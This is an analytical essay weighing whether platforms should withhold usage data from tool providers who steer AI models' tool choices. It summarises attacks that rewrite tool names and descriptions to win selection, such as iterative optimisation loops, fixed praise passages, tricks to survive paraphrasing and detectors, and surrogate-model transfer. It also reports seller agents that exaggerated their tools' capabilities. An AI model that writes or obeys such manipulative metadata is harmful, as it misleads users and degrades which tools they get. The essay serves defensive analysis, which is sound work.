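# Withholding usage data from tool providers to slow the manipulation of AI systems

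## How providers influence an AI system's choices, and the case for withholding data

Withholding usage data is a possible defence against companies that manipulate which tools an AI system uses. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude handle many requests by calling tools, separate programs that fetch a forecast, search a shop or send an email. Outside companies supply many of these tools and write the text the assistant uses to choose among them. A company that learns how often the assistant picks its tool can keep rewriting the text until that figure stops rising. The defence is to give companies the figure less often, less precisely or after a delay.

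The platform is the company that runs the AI system and decides which data outsiders receive. A provider is an outside party whose tool, app or content the system may choose. In 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to apps from outside developers and announced experiments in suggesting apps during a conversation, based on its context, app usage patterns and user preferences (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*). *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) starts from the incentive this kind of market creates: a provider gains traffic each time a model picks its tool, so the tool's listing is also an advertisement.

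### How a model picks a tool

Suppose a user asks for the weather in San Francisco, as in the example on Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool*. Each weather provider has already supplied its tool metadata, which is the name, description and parameter list that a model uses to decide whether to call the tool. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of a tool named "WeatherAPI", with the description "Returns current weather for a given city" and one parameter, the city. The choice then takes four steps.

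1. The request reaches the model.
2. A search narrows the catalogue to a few candidates. Claude gets worse at choosing once it has more than 30 to 50 tools in view, so Anthropic's software first searches tool names, descriptions and parameters, and returns up to five matches by default.
3. The model reads the full metadata of those candidates.
4. It calls one of them, passing along "San Francisco", and uses the result in its answer.

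OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a slightly different design, in which the model sees tools' names and descriptions from the start (for a bundle of tools, only the bundle's own) and then loads the full definitions it needs. In either design, the provider's wording affects both whether a tool is shortlisted and whether the model calls it. Neither step compares the forecasts themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without the user naming one.

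Suppose the search returns five weather tools that do the same job. A tool's selection rate is the share of relevant requests in which the model chooses it, and if nothing separates the five, each has a rate of about 20%. Sneh and colleagues tested six models on groups of five real tools, and before any tampering the average rate was between 18.9% and 20.2% on every model. The average is bound to be near 20% when the five shares add up to about 100%, but individual tools can start far from it. When two identical tools differed only in a "1" or a "2" at the end of the name, the model Qwen2.5-7B picked number 1 in 72.6% of trials. List order also matters. Given two identical listings, two small OpenAI models in Wang's study picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second more often. An even 20% each is therefore a simplification,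 but a useful starting point.

### What counts as steering

Steering means changing what an AI system chooses by changing the text it reads about the options. For example, one of the five weather providers gets more calls by adding a sentence to its description, without changing its forecasts. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih et al., 2025) reports a test in which the added sentence called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B both used tools with that sentence more than seven times as much as identical tools with their original descriptions.

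Wang then removed the urging and kept only praise. A script checked that the phrases, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", contained no numbers or words about capability. When the models chose between two tools, four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share by 44 points on GPT-5.4-nano and 43 on GPT-5.4-mini. A verifiable claim, such as a 9 km forecast grid, worked about as well as a single superlative. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when it was praised, but when a tool's numeric limit was too low for the task, praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 16% to 51%. Both models are small, and in Wang's earlier exploratory tests sales copy had much less effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on DeepSeek-V3, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the model.

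Honest improvements to a tool's description also change a model's choices. If a weather provider adds that it covers only Europe, the model should stop calling it for San Francisco, and everyone is better off. Such an edit tells the model something true about what the tool does, while steering wins calls that the tool's merits do not explain. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* (plugins are packages of tools and instructions) call for accurate descriptions without comparisons or unverifiable claims. They rule out tool names such as "pick_me" and "best", along with any attempt to influence the model to select one plugin's tools over another's. Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* requires descriptions to be narrow and match what the software does. The distinction is still hard to enforce, since a phrase such as "reliable hourly forecasts" could be either an honest description or steering.

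Steering also differs from prompt injection. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) defines prompt injection as an attacker embedding malicious instructions in content that a model is likely to process, in order to override the model's intended behaviour. An example would be a hidden instruction in a weather tool's description to forward the user's emails. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions with hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions, but a filter for those will not catch "world-class", because any reviewer can read it.

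Steering also doesn't require a jailbreak, meaning text that gets a model to do what its safety training rules out. Sneh and colleagues note that a jailbreak succeeds once it gets past the defences, whereas a steering provider has to bias the model's choice repeatedly, across different requests. A jailbreaker can read the result in their own chat window, but a provider wants to win requests from strangers and never sees most of them, so a platform's statistics are useful to it.

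### The optimisation loop

A provider with access to such statistics can improve its text by trial and error:

1. Edit. The weather provider renames its tool or rewrites a sentence of the description.
2. Deploy. It publishes the new version, and the model starts to read it.
3. Observe. It checks whether the selection rate has moved from 20%.
4. Keep or discard. If the rate went up, the new text becomes the starting point for the next edit; if not, the old text returns.

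Sneh and colleagues compare this to A/B testing, the common commercial practice of trying several versions and keeping the one that performs best. The comparison is apt because platforms recommend much the same routine to honest developers. In *Optimize Metadata*, OpenAI advises them to change one field at a time, log revisions and test results, and review tool-call analytics every week. An honest developer and one trying to steer the AI system may therefore differ only in the first step, when they decide what to write.

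Deployment need not slow the loop much. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans the servers behind published plugins daily for changed tools, and developers can request an immediate scan. Eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. Changes to the plugin's listing take longer because they need a new package and a review. A weather provider could therefore try a new tool description every day, if each one passes the checks and a day's figures are enough to learn from.

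In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents act as the providers. They took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from a public store and gave each tool a seller agent instructed to get it selected more often. The prompt did not mention rivals or honesty. Before each of nineteen rounds, a seller saw its tool's original description, input format and one real output record. It also saw every current description and how many times buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. Buyer agents then chose a tool for each of 360 questions, using only the descriptions. The researchers had run every tool on every target beforehand, so they knew which choices would have produced an answer.

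Sellers on all five commercial models rewrote their text in 77–100% of their turns. They claimed that their tools returned more and more data fields, including some that the tools fail to return for most targets. This did buyers little harm under four of the models. Under the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until they all sounded alike, and buyers mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. Buyers' success on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would get by picking at random. Nobody had asked these sellers to deceive anyone, and the descriptions were ordinary product copy.

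The experiment shows where competitive rewriting can lead, but it is a poor measure of how much the selection counts contributed. Sellers in all 20 markets received both the counts and their rivals' text, so copying rivals may have done more of the damage than using the counts. Each round also began in a new session with no memory, so a seller could not compare its own versions over time and could hardly keep what worked and drop what did not.

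### What a platform might share, and how it might hold back

A feedback signal is any information a provider can use to learn how a change to its text affected the model's choices. Platforms hold five kinds of data that are such signals or help a provider act on them. The figures in the table are invented.

| Data | In the weather example | Use to a provider who steers |
|---|---|---|
| Call counts | 4,000 calls this week | Show a rise or fall, whatever the cause |
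| Selection rate relative to rivals | 20% for this tool, 31% for the leader | Shows the effect of wording apart from demand |
| Error logs | 60 failed calls for towns without coverage | Show which requests the text attracts by mistake |
| Request samples | "Will it rain in Oslo on Friday?" | Show which words and needs to write for |
| Rivals' metadata | The other four names and descriptions | Shows what to copy or outdo |

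Providers can easily confuse call counts with selection rates. In a week of storms, all five tools get more calls, and a provider that had just edited its description might credit the edit. Using the relative rate avoids that error. Request samples, which are examples of real user requests that a platform shares with providers, and rivals' metadata help a provider choose its next edit. They are not strictly feedback, because they need not change when the provider changes its text. ToolTweak, the automated attack that Sneh and colleagues built, assumes that the provider has relative usage figures and a request sample, and can see every competing tool.

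A platform can restrict any of this data in four ways. It can limit how many figures, log entries or samples a provider gets in a given period. It can add noise by shifting each figure by a random amount before the provider sees it. It can delay figures, releasing them days or weeks after the requests they describe. It can also aggregate the data, reporting only totals over long periods, large groups of requests or several tools at once.

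Each one disrupts the third step of the loop. Suppose the weather provider's edit on Monday raised its true selection rate from 20% to 24%. Under a limit, the provider may get one reading this month instead of one a day, so it can judge only one edit. Because of noise, that reading may be 19% rather than 24%, leading the provider to discard a change that worked. A three-week delay forces it either to wait before the next edit or to keep editing without knowing whether Monday's edit worked. A quarterly total combines the results for Monday's text with those for every other version that ran that quarter, so the provider can't isolate the edit's effect.

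### The case for withholding

OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid steering, and they screen what providers submit. Screening requires a judgement on every description, and the judgement is hard when the wording is only slightly slanted. Restricting data avoids it, because the measure acts on the loop and leaves the words alone. For the same reason it cannot spare the honest. The case for it comes down to four premises, which the sections below test in order:

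1. Providers who steer need feedback.
2. The platform controls that feedback.
3. Degrading the feedback slows these providers materially.
4. Honest providers lose less than users and competitors gain.

The argument needs all four premises. The first already looks doubtful, at least in its strong form. Faghih and colleagues got their sevenfold increase from a fixed sentence, and Wang's praise came from a prepared list, so a provider could use either without seeing any usage data. The premise therefore depends on how much feedback can improve on a good first guess.

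Platforms do not have full control either. The custom apps that OpenAI describes in its white paper run on servers belonging to the customer or a partner, and whoever runs a server can count the calls that reach it. A provider might also practice on a surrogate model, which it runs itself as a stand-in for the platform's model. The platform does hold the requests in which the model chose another provider.

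The third premise is about speed, and much of it depends on the word "materially". If a provider needs six months to reach a selection rate that used to take a week, the delay hurts the provider only if the platform uses the time, for example to catch the provider's text in review or to replace the model that the text influenced.

As for the fourth, the *Toolflation* markets suggest that withholding data could have a real downside. In eleven of the sixteen markets where exaggeration stayed mild, buyers ended with a higher success rate than under the vendors' original descriptions, apparently because sellers had learned to name the fields their tools return. Hiding the selection counts from everyone might have prevented the collapse under Gemini 3.8 Flash, but might equally have prevented those improvements.

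## How much each signal helps a provider who manipulates its listing

The ToolTweak attack by Sneh and colleagues is the most direct test of the first premise, that providers who manipulate their listings need feedback. The attacker receives the kind of data a platform could withhold, and the researchers repeated some runs without some of that data.

### The ToolTweak experiment

The researchers took ten tasks from ToolBench, a collection of real web services. The tasks include weather forecasting, geocoding and email validation. For each task they picked five tools that could do the job and generated 100 user requests. A language model played the provider. It could rewrite its tool's name and description but not the parameter list. Each attack ran for ten rounds:

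1. The target model, whose choices the provider wants to change, handles the 100 requests with all five tools in view.
2. The researchers work out the share of requests in which it chose the provider's tool.
3. The attacking model sees that selection rate, its earlier versions and their rates, the four rivals' metadata and up to ten of the requests.
4. It writes a new name and description for the next round.

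At the end, the provider keeps the version with the highest rate. Each of the 50 tools was used in turn as the provider's tool, and the table shows averages across all 50. In these runs, the same model wrote the text and chose among the tools.

| Target model | Original text | After ToolTweak | With a fixed passage of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
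| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

ToolTweak raised selection rates on all six models, by between 14 points (Llama 3.1) and 61 points (DeepSeek).

The statistics in ToolTweak came from running the target model directly, not from a platform, and were much cleaner than anything a real provider would see. Every round used the same 100 requests, rivals never edited their listings, and the tool's new selection rate was available as soon as its text changed. No search step could drop the tool before the model saw it. On a real platform, a change in the weekly rate would mix the effect of the edit with the effects of different requests, rivals' edits, reporting delays and search. ToolTweak therefore probably overstates what a provider could learn from 100 real requests,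 although a popular tool would get far more than 100 requests per version.

The feedback may also have been more detailed than a single percentage. In the formal description of the attack, the attacking model receives only the rate, but according to its instructions, it receives a list of requests and whether the tool won each one. In one published extract, an attacking model whose tool was stuck at 0% lists the rival tools that kept winning. A platform that shared only a weekly rate would reveal less than this.

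### What each signal was worth

Sneh and colleagues varied the attacker's information on DeepSeek, the model on which the attack worked best.

| What the attacker could see | Selection rate on DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, ten sample requests, all four rivals | 81.6% |
| Selection rate, two sample requests, all four rivals | about 74.4% |
| Selection rate, ten sample requests, no rivals | about 73% |
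| Selection rate only | about 60% |

Going from two sample requests to ten added about 7 points, and seeing the rivals' metadata added about 9, both modest next to the total gain of 61 points. A few requests might be nearly enough. For example, a weather provider who has read two questions about rain in a named city can guess most of the others.

Removing everything except the rate caused a loss of about 22 points, more than those two figures combined. That setting also removed the last two sample requests and the attacker's view of its own tool's full parameter list, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the extra loss.

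A provider that sees rivals' names and descriptions can also simply copy them. When Gemini failed to raise its tool's rate by rewriting, it sometimes copied a competitor's name. The software rejected duplicate names, but it might have accepted a near-copy.

The remaining 40 points are the rise from the original 20% to the 60% that the attacker reached with the rate alone. The experiment doesn't show how much of that rise came from the statistics, because every version gave the attacker the rate. An attacker with no figures would still have known how to write persuasively, and might have reached 40% or 60% on the first attempt.

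The results by round suggest that much of the gain did not depend on trial and error. On every model except Llama 3.1, the largest jump came with the first rewrite, when the provider had seen only one reading, for its original text, and had no second version to compare it with. The later rounds added at most 20 points on DeepSeek and less on the others. If they added the full 20 on DeepSeek, the first rewrite had already reached about 62%. One rewrite by a provider that could see the requests and rivals would then have done about as well as ten rounds by a provider that could see only the rate.

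Some of the later gain is probably luck. The reported figure is the best of ten readings, and Sneh and colleagues did not measure the winning text again on new requests. If each reading were an independent sample of 100 requests, a text with a true rate of 60% would score about 67% in the best of nine readings. Luck probably added less than that here, because the requests stayed the same and the target model ran at its least random setting. Even so, 20 points is best read as an upper limit on what the later rounds added.

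*MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) guarded better against chance results. The researchers attacked agent skills, packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Their attacker runs its own contests between rival descriptions, notes why it lost, and rewrites its best version so far. The researchers repeated each contest with the candidates in a new random order, measured old versions again in every round, and ran the final test on tasks the attacker had never seen. The attack still succeeded in 74% of those tests on average, across four collections of skills and two agents.

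### The fixed passage that needed no feedback

The last column of the first table is the strongest evidence against the premise. Sneh and colleagues added the same short passage to every tool description, without adjusting it to the task or looking at a selection rate. The passage, which they adapted from earlier experiments by Faghih and colleagues, praised the tool, urged the model to use it, and claimed that the tool had many users and was trusted by OpenAI.

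This fixed passage beat ToolTweak on five of the six models. Its lead was 3 points on GPT-OSS, 15 on Qwen2.5 and 39 on Grok 3 Mini. On DeepSeek, ToolTweak led by 13 points. The comparison slightly favours ToolTweak, because its score could come from the best of ten versions, while the fixed passage had only one.

On a platform with no other protection, a provider who is willing to make such claims has little need for usage statistics. Withholding them would mostly affect providers who write more carefully. But the comparison leaves open whether feedback would help the first kind of provider. ToolTweak's attacker had instructions to make its claims sound factual and to write text that would survive rewording, which probably reduced how often its tool was selected. A provider could also start from the fixed passage and improve it by trial and error, but none of these runs tested that.

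### When the platform rewrites the descriptions

One weakness of the fixed passage is that a platform can remove it. Sneh and colleagues tested this by having the target model paraphrase each description in neutral language before choosing a tool. They ran three attacks against this defence: the fixed passage, the text ToolTweak had already produced for the unprotected system, and a new ToolTweak run in which the attacker saw selection rates from the protected system.

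| Target model | Fixed passage | Existing ToolTweak text | ToolTweak run against paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 30.2% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 22.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 21.3% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.7% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the fixed passage's effect on three models. On Grok 3 Mini, the passage's selection rate fell from 89% to 23%, close to an even share. The existing ToolTweak text lost less, between 7 and 33 percentage points. An attacker who could iterate against the protected system regained 5 to 12 points, which completely cancelled the defence on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

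With paraphrasing in place, the order of the attacks reverses, and the iterated attack beats the fixed passage on every model, by 14 to 30 points. This may be because the provider can't tell in advance which claims will survive. A neutral rewrite will probably delete "the best weather tool", but it may keep "hourly forecasts from 40,000 stations", which sounds like a fact. A provider who sees the selection rate can find out which kind of claim still works. On this evidence, feedback helps a provider most when another defence has already removed the easy tricks, so withholding it makes most sense alongside such a defence.

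One reason not to put too much weight on the 14 to 30 points is that the paraphrasing changed descriptions but left names alone. ToolTweak rewrites names as well as descriptions, while the fixed passage leaves the name unchanged, and the researchers found that names had a strong influence. Some of the iterated attack's lead may therefore come from a flattering name, which a provider could choose without any data. Testing the fixed passage with such a name would settle this.

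Second, only the 5 to 12 points of the lead come from feedback on the protected system, and they are also the part most exposed to luck. The new run's figure is the best of ten readings. The existing text had already been selected elsewhere, so its rate under paraphrasing was not raised by picking the best reading. Chance could explain much of a difference this size on any one model, although all six moved in the same direction.

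The researchers also considered a filter on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity alone would have been little use, because ToolTweak's descriptions were on average slightly more predictable than the human ones and the two ranges almost completely overlapped. But the manipulated descriptions were much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. A provider who learned of such a filter could presumably write shorter text.

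### How much iteration adds in other attacks

*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison that ToolTweak lacks, between a tool whose metadata came straight from a prompted model and one whose metadata was refined in an improvement loop. In each round of the loop, a model writes a batch of new versions and the attacker measures how often an agent calls each one. Each version is scored on its call rate plus a bonus for improving on the version it came from, and the highest scorers go through to the next round. The attacker gets all its feedback from its own simulation, which uses public examples of requests and tools, and none from the platform.

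The tests covered ten kinds of work, such as IT operations and portfolio management. In one setting the attacker knew the field and the agent's existing tools, and in the other it knew neither. The table shows how often agents called the planted tool. These rates can't be compared with ToolTweak's, which are shares of a market with four equal rivals.

| Model | Field known, no loop | Field known, with loop | Field unknown, no loop | Field unknown, with loop |
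|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.6% | 95.6% | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.4% | 94.8% | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.4% | 94.5% | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 81.4% | 6.8% | 23.1% |

When the attacker knew the field, the loop added 4 to 12 points to a rate that was already above 70%. When the attacker did not know the field, the loop added 3 to 16 points, which more than tripled the rate on GPT-4o-mini. Knowing the field mattered more than the loop. On all four models, an attacker who knew the field but had no loop did at least as well as one who had only the loop, although the difference on Gemma-3 was only half a point. A company that sells weather data already knows what people ask about the weather, so a realistic attacker would know the field and gain less from feedback.

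Mo and colleagues also tested a defence that added rules to the agent's instructions telling it to refuse suspicious tools. If feedback always mattered more behind a defence, the loop's advantage should have grown on every model. With the field known, it grew from 9 to 14 points on GPT-4o-mini, but shrank from 12 to 4 on Gemma-3 and changed little on the other two models. It would be better to run the loop against the rules themselves, as Sneh and colleagues did with paraphrasing.

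### Coarse feedback, detailed feedback and none

A more recent study, *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), compares attacks that use different amounts of feedback. In each test, Llama 3.3 70B was given ten tools, including the right one for the request and the attacker's imitation of it. An attack succeeded when the model chose the imitation. The tests used tools from real MCP servers and an older benchmark called MetaTool.

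| Attack | Feedback it uses | Real MCP tools | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPMA | None | 43% | 45% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | Overall selection rate | 73% | 54% |
| TSA, the new attack | Outcome of each attempt | 89% | 88% |

GAPMA, which rewrites a description in the style of an advertisement, won 43% of requests, about what an exact copy of the right tool would win. Without any attack, Llama chose the right tool for 82% of requests on the real MCP tools, so a copy that split those evenly with the original would win 41%. The advertising style therefore added almost nothing here. Wang's similar phrases added more than 40 percentage points on two small OpenAI models, so this effect too depends on the model.

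The overall rate helped a lot on the real tools but not much on MetaTool. TSA did well on both. For each attempt, its attacker learns whether the model chose the imitation, the original, an unrelated tool or no tool, and each outcome leads to a different kind of edit. But the three attacks also differ in many other ways. For example, TSA starts from ten drafts and shows its writing model past successes and failures side by side. The gaps in the table therefore do not measure the effect of feedback alone.

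Tests of TSA with some of its parts switched off come closer to the comparison that ToolTweak lacks. In the simplest version, a model repeatedly rephrased the description without regard to the outcomes and reached 40%, again about what a plain copy would get. Adjusting the size of the edits to recent progress, and showing the model which texts had worked and which had failed, raised this to 57%. Both versions revised the description using a single request and a fixed set of tools, so the absolute rates are low, but the 17-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the outcomes helped.

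The study also supports the idea that feedback matters most when a provider has to get past a defence. Dai and colleagues tested ToolHijacker, an attack that adds explicit commands to choose the tool. It succeeded 75% of the time on the real tools, but a detector built on a language model flagged 85% of its descriptions, compared with almost none of GAPMA's and none of TSA's. So where a platform screens for obvious manipulation, the comparison is between 43% success with no feedback and 89% with detailed feedback, which makes the first premise look fairly strong. But the feedback came entirely from a model that the attacker ran itself, so the platform had none to withhold, and the resulting text still won 92% of the time on GPT-5.

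### Newer models

The ToolTweak experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, at least three of which are small enough to run on a single good computer. Text from the Attractive Metadata Attack still works on some later models. In *A2M* (2026), agents built on GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 called the malicious tool in roughly 63–76% of runs.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, changing one part of a tool's metadata at a time. The parameter list, which ToolTweak's attacker could not change, had the largest and most consistent effect. In the weather task, all five models preferred a tool whose parameter was called "location" to one that called it "input". For sending email, renaming the parameter "to" as "recipient_id" cut a tool's share to between 1% and 10%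 against an otherwise identical rival, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number rather than an address. Descriptions that explained the parameters also helped. Tool names had little effect, although Li and colleagues compared only ordinary names, not boastful ones.

A provider can make these edits without usage data. The better parameter names are mostly common ones, which anyone can find by reading other listings, and the study is public. Most of the edits are also honest improvements, since a clear parameter list helps the model call the tool correctly.

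A tool's position in the list could make its provider's own usage figures harder to interpret. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models picked whichever came first in at least 92% of trials. Sneh and colleagues shuffled the list in their experiments to avoid this problem. If a platform's ordering changes from week to week, a provider may see its selection rate rise or fall sharply for reasons unrelated to the text of its listing.

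## What a provider can learn without the platform's help

A provider can get feedback without the platform's help. It can read its own server's records, pose as an ordinary user and send test requests, or practise on a model that it runs itself. These methods count against the second premise in the case for withholding, which is that the platform controls the feedback.

### The provider's own server

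When ChatGPT calls a weather tool, the call goes to the provider's server, where the provider can record it. The call has to contain whatever the tool needs, such as "San Francisco". According to OpenAI's *Reference*, ChatGPT can also attach an anonymised user ID, an anonymised conversation ID, the user's language and a rough location. The provider can use these to count its users, check how many return, and group the calls that belong to one conversation.

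These records may be all that a developer has. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is there an analytics dashboard for published ChatGPT Apps?*, OpenAI has no dedicated dashboard showing how many users have connected an app. The reply suggests that developers count sign-ins and log calls on their own servers.

Providers can already log tool calls with several outside packages. Yavio, a free package for ChatGPT apps, records which tools the model calls, how often, for whom and with what parameters. PostHog's *See everything agents do on your MCP server* describes a similar product that also stores the tool's response and, where it can, the name of the model that made the call. PostHog's *Capturing agent intent* explains that, by default, the software adds a field to the tool's parameter list for the model to explain in 15 to 25 words why it is calling the tool. A weather provider might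 then read that a user is planning a hike and wants to avoid rain. Adding the field could change how often models pick the tool, which is what the provider wants to measure, since Li and colleagues found that the parameter list had the largest influence on which tool a model picks.

OpenAI's rules restrict this kind of collection. A tool may ask for the user's intent only if the answer meaningfully improves how the tool works. PostHog's default wording, "For analytics only", seems to conflict with that rule. Providers may not ask for the full conversation, and they may track query patterns only if they disclose the tracking, keep it narrow and give users control over it. But the data is stored on the provider's server, where OpenAI can't easily check what happens to it.

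A provider already has its call counts, its error logs and something close to a request sample. It can often read rivals' metadata in public listings. Of the five kinds of data a platform might share, the provider clearly lacks only its selection rate relative to rivals.

### The requests that never arrive

If a model is offered a provider's weather tool but selects a rival, the provider's server receives nothing. The provider's log shows only the number of calls, which is the number of relevant requests multiplied by the selection rate. Two weeks with different numbers of requests and different selection rates can therefore produce the same log.

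| Week | Weather requests | Selection rate | Calls in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| After an edit that worked | 20,000 | 24% | 4,800 |
| After an edit that did nothing, in a stormy week | 24,000 | 20% | 4,800 |

Developers already run into this problem. In *Requesting App Store Analytics Data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer named Jonathan wrote that everyone he had talked to seemed to be getting only bot traffic. They couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's app store had no visitors or they had done something wrong with their apps.

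A provider can sometimes tell whether calls rose because it improved a tool's description or because demand rose. A storm raises calls from one region, whereas a better description should raise them everywhere, so the rough location attached to each call helps to tell the two apart. The provider can also check a second tool that it has not edited, such as one for air quality, to see whether demand for that sort of data has risen in general.

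The provider can also switch between the old and new text on alternate days. If demand varies by about 20% from day to day, the provider would need roughly eight days of each version for a rise in the selection rate from 20% to 24% to reach twice the typical chance difference. A rise from 20% to 60% would triple the calls, which the provider would notice almost at once. ToolTweak's gains on DeepSeek were of this size, so a provider with an equally effective edit would hardly need to know the denominator.

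Some analytics companies have used session starts as a rough substitute for the usage data that the platform withholds. Alpic's *Launch week #1* describes a count of initialisation requests, the messages an assistant sends when it first connects to a server. This count should grow with the number of people who have the tool connected, though a session start does not mean that anyone asked a question the tool could help with.

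That substitute is disappearing. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project released a version of the standard in which each request stands alone and an assistant doesn't have to ask what a server can do before using it. According to the project's release candidate announcement, assistants can also reuse a saved list of tools for as long as the server permits. With assistants that adopt this version, a server may receive nothing from users whose model never picks its tool. The stated benefit was that servers become easier to run, and nothing suggests anyone meant to hide data from providers.

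Software that records unmet needs doesn't supply the missing data either. PostHog's *MCP missing capability reports* describes an extra tool that a model can call to report that it found nothing suitable. The provider gets a report only if the model calls that tool, and there is no need for that call when a rival has already supplied the forecast.

The platform also controls part of what the log contains. In *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai*, a developer posted a call that arrived without the user ID, language or location that OpenAI's documentation still listed, and another developer reported the same problem. The omission may have been a fault, but a platform could remove those details on purpose. It could not remove the city from a weather request, because the tool needs it to return a forecast.

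### Test requests from an ordinary account

A provider that sends the requests itself knows how many there were, and which competing tool the model picked when it didn't pick the provider's. In *Optimize Metadata*, OpenAI advises honest developers to write a set of prompts, run it in ChatGPT's developer mode, record which tool the model picks, and repeat the test after each revision. The set should include some prompts that name the product, some that only describe what the user wants, and some that other tools should handle.

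The main burden is the number of requests, which depends on how small an improvement the provider wants to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, distinguishing 24% from 20% takes about 1,700 requests per version, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Distinguishing 60% from 20% takes about 20. If someone types each request by hand at one per minute, the first test would take about 28 hours per version and the second about 20 minutes. Using the same prompts for both versions should reduce these numbers somewhat.

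A test account also differs from a real user's account in ways that affect the result:

- **Memory.** Scrunch's *ChatGPT's app marketplace is open* (2025), a company blog post about building a test app, reports that developer mode had no memory at the time. Real users may have told ChatGPT months ago which weather service they like.
- **Personalisation.** A new account has no habits or preferences for ChatGPT's experimental app suggestions to draw on.
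- **Installed tools.** The provider's own tool is always connected to its test account, but the provider doesn't know what else real users have connected. This can matter a good deal. When Dai and colleagues doubled the list from ten tools to twenty, the success of their TSA attack on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 89% to 80%. With ten tools, of which three could genuinely do the job, it fell to 76%.

Even the choice of testing software can change a test's result. The forum thread *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps* describes an app that responded correctly in an outside testing program. In ChatGPT itself, the app opened when its developer named it but rarely when the developer only described a task, such as booking a trip.

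The test prompts are another weak point. A provider can base them on its own logs, but those contain only requests for which the model chose its tool. If the model always sends "Should I take an umbrella?" to a rival, the provider may never think to test it.

These differences probably distort the selection rate more than the comparison between two versions of a description. A description that wins more often on an empty account should usually win more often for real users too, even if both rates are wrong, though none of these sources tests this directly. If it holds, test requests are good enough for most of the trial and error in the optimisation loop, unless the platform links the test accounts to the provider and restricts them.

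### Practising on a surrogate model

With a surrogate, a provider can test as many versions as it likes without the platform seeing any of them. The surrogate can even be the platform's own model, if the company sells access to it. Dai and colleagues ran their GPT-5 tests through OpenAI's paid developer interface, with their own instructions and list of tools. A provider who did the same would have the right model, but would still have to guess at ChatGPT's instructions, its search step and the information it has about each user.

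Two attacks go further and are designed for an attacker with no access to the target. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the older one, ToolHijacker. Its attacker knows the kind of request it wants to win and the format of the tool metadata. It doesn't know which model the platform uses, how the search works or which other tools are in the catalogue, and it can't send test requests.

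The attacker therefore builds a small imitation of the system, with five invented requests, four invented rival tools for each, a search program and a surrogate model. It writes one part of the tool's description to match the requests, so that the search will find the tool. The other part is meant to get the model to choose the tool, and a second model revises this part until the surrogate picks the tool for all five requests or the attempts run out.

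Shi and colleagues optimised this text on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on eight models, including Llama 3.3. The models chose the attacker's tool for between 83% and nearly 100% of requests on the MetaTool benchmark and between 78% and 93% on ToolBench. GPT-4o chose it for 96% on MetaTool and 85% on ToolBench. Even with ToolBench's catalogue of 9,650 tools, the search put the attacker's tool on the shortlist for 95% of requests.

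TSA's attacker works under the same restrictions. Dai and colleagues optimised the descriptions using Llama 3.3 70B as the surrogate, then tested them on four models not used in the optimisation. TSA won an average of 81.9% of requests across those four models and two benchmarks, only about 6 points below the roughly 88% it won on Llama. The optimisation took an average of 273 seconds per task on data-centre chips.

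The table shows the results on tools from real MCP servers. GAPMA uses no feedback, and the other three attacks practised on Llama.

| Attack | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3.8 27B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPMA | 43% | 45% | 41% | 25% | 36% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 73% | 77% | 69% | 74% | 67% |
| ToolHijacker | 75% | 43% | 72% | 72% | 81% |
| TSA | 89% | 91% | 79% | 75% | 92% |

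### Why transfer sometimes fails

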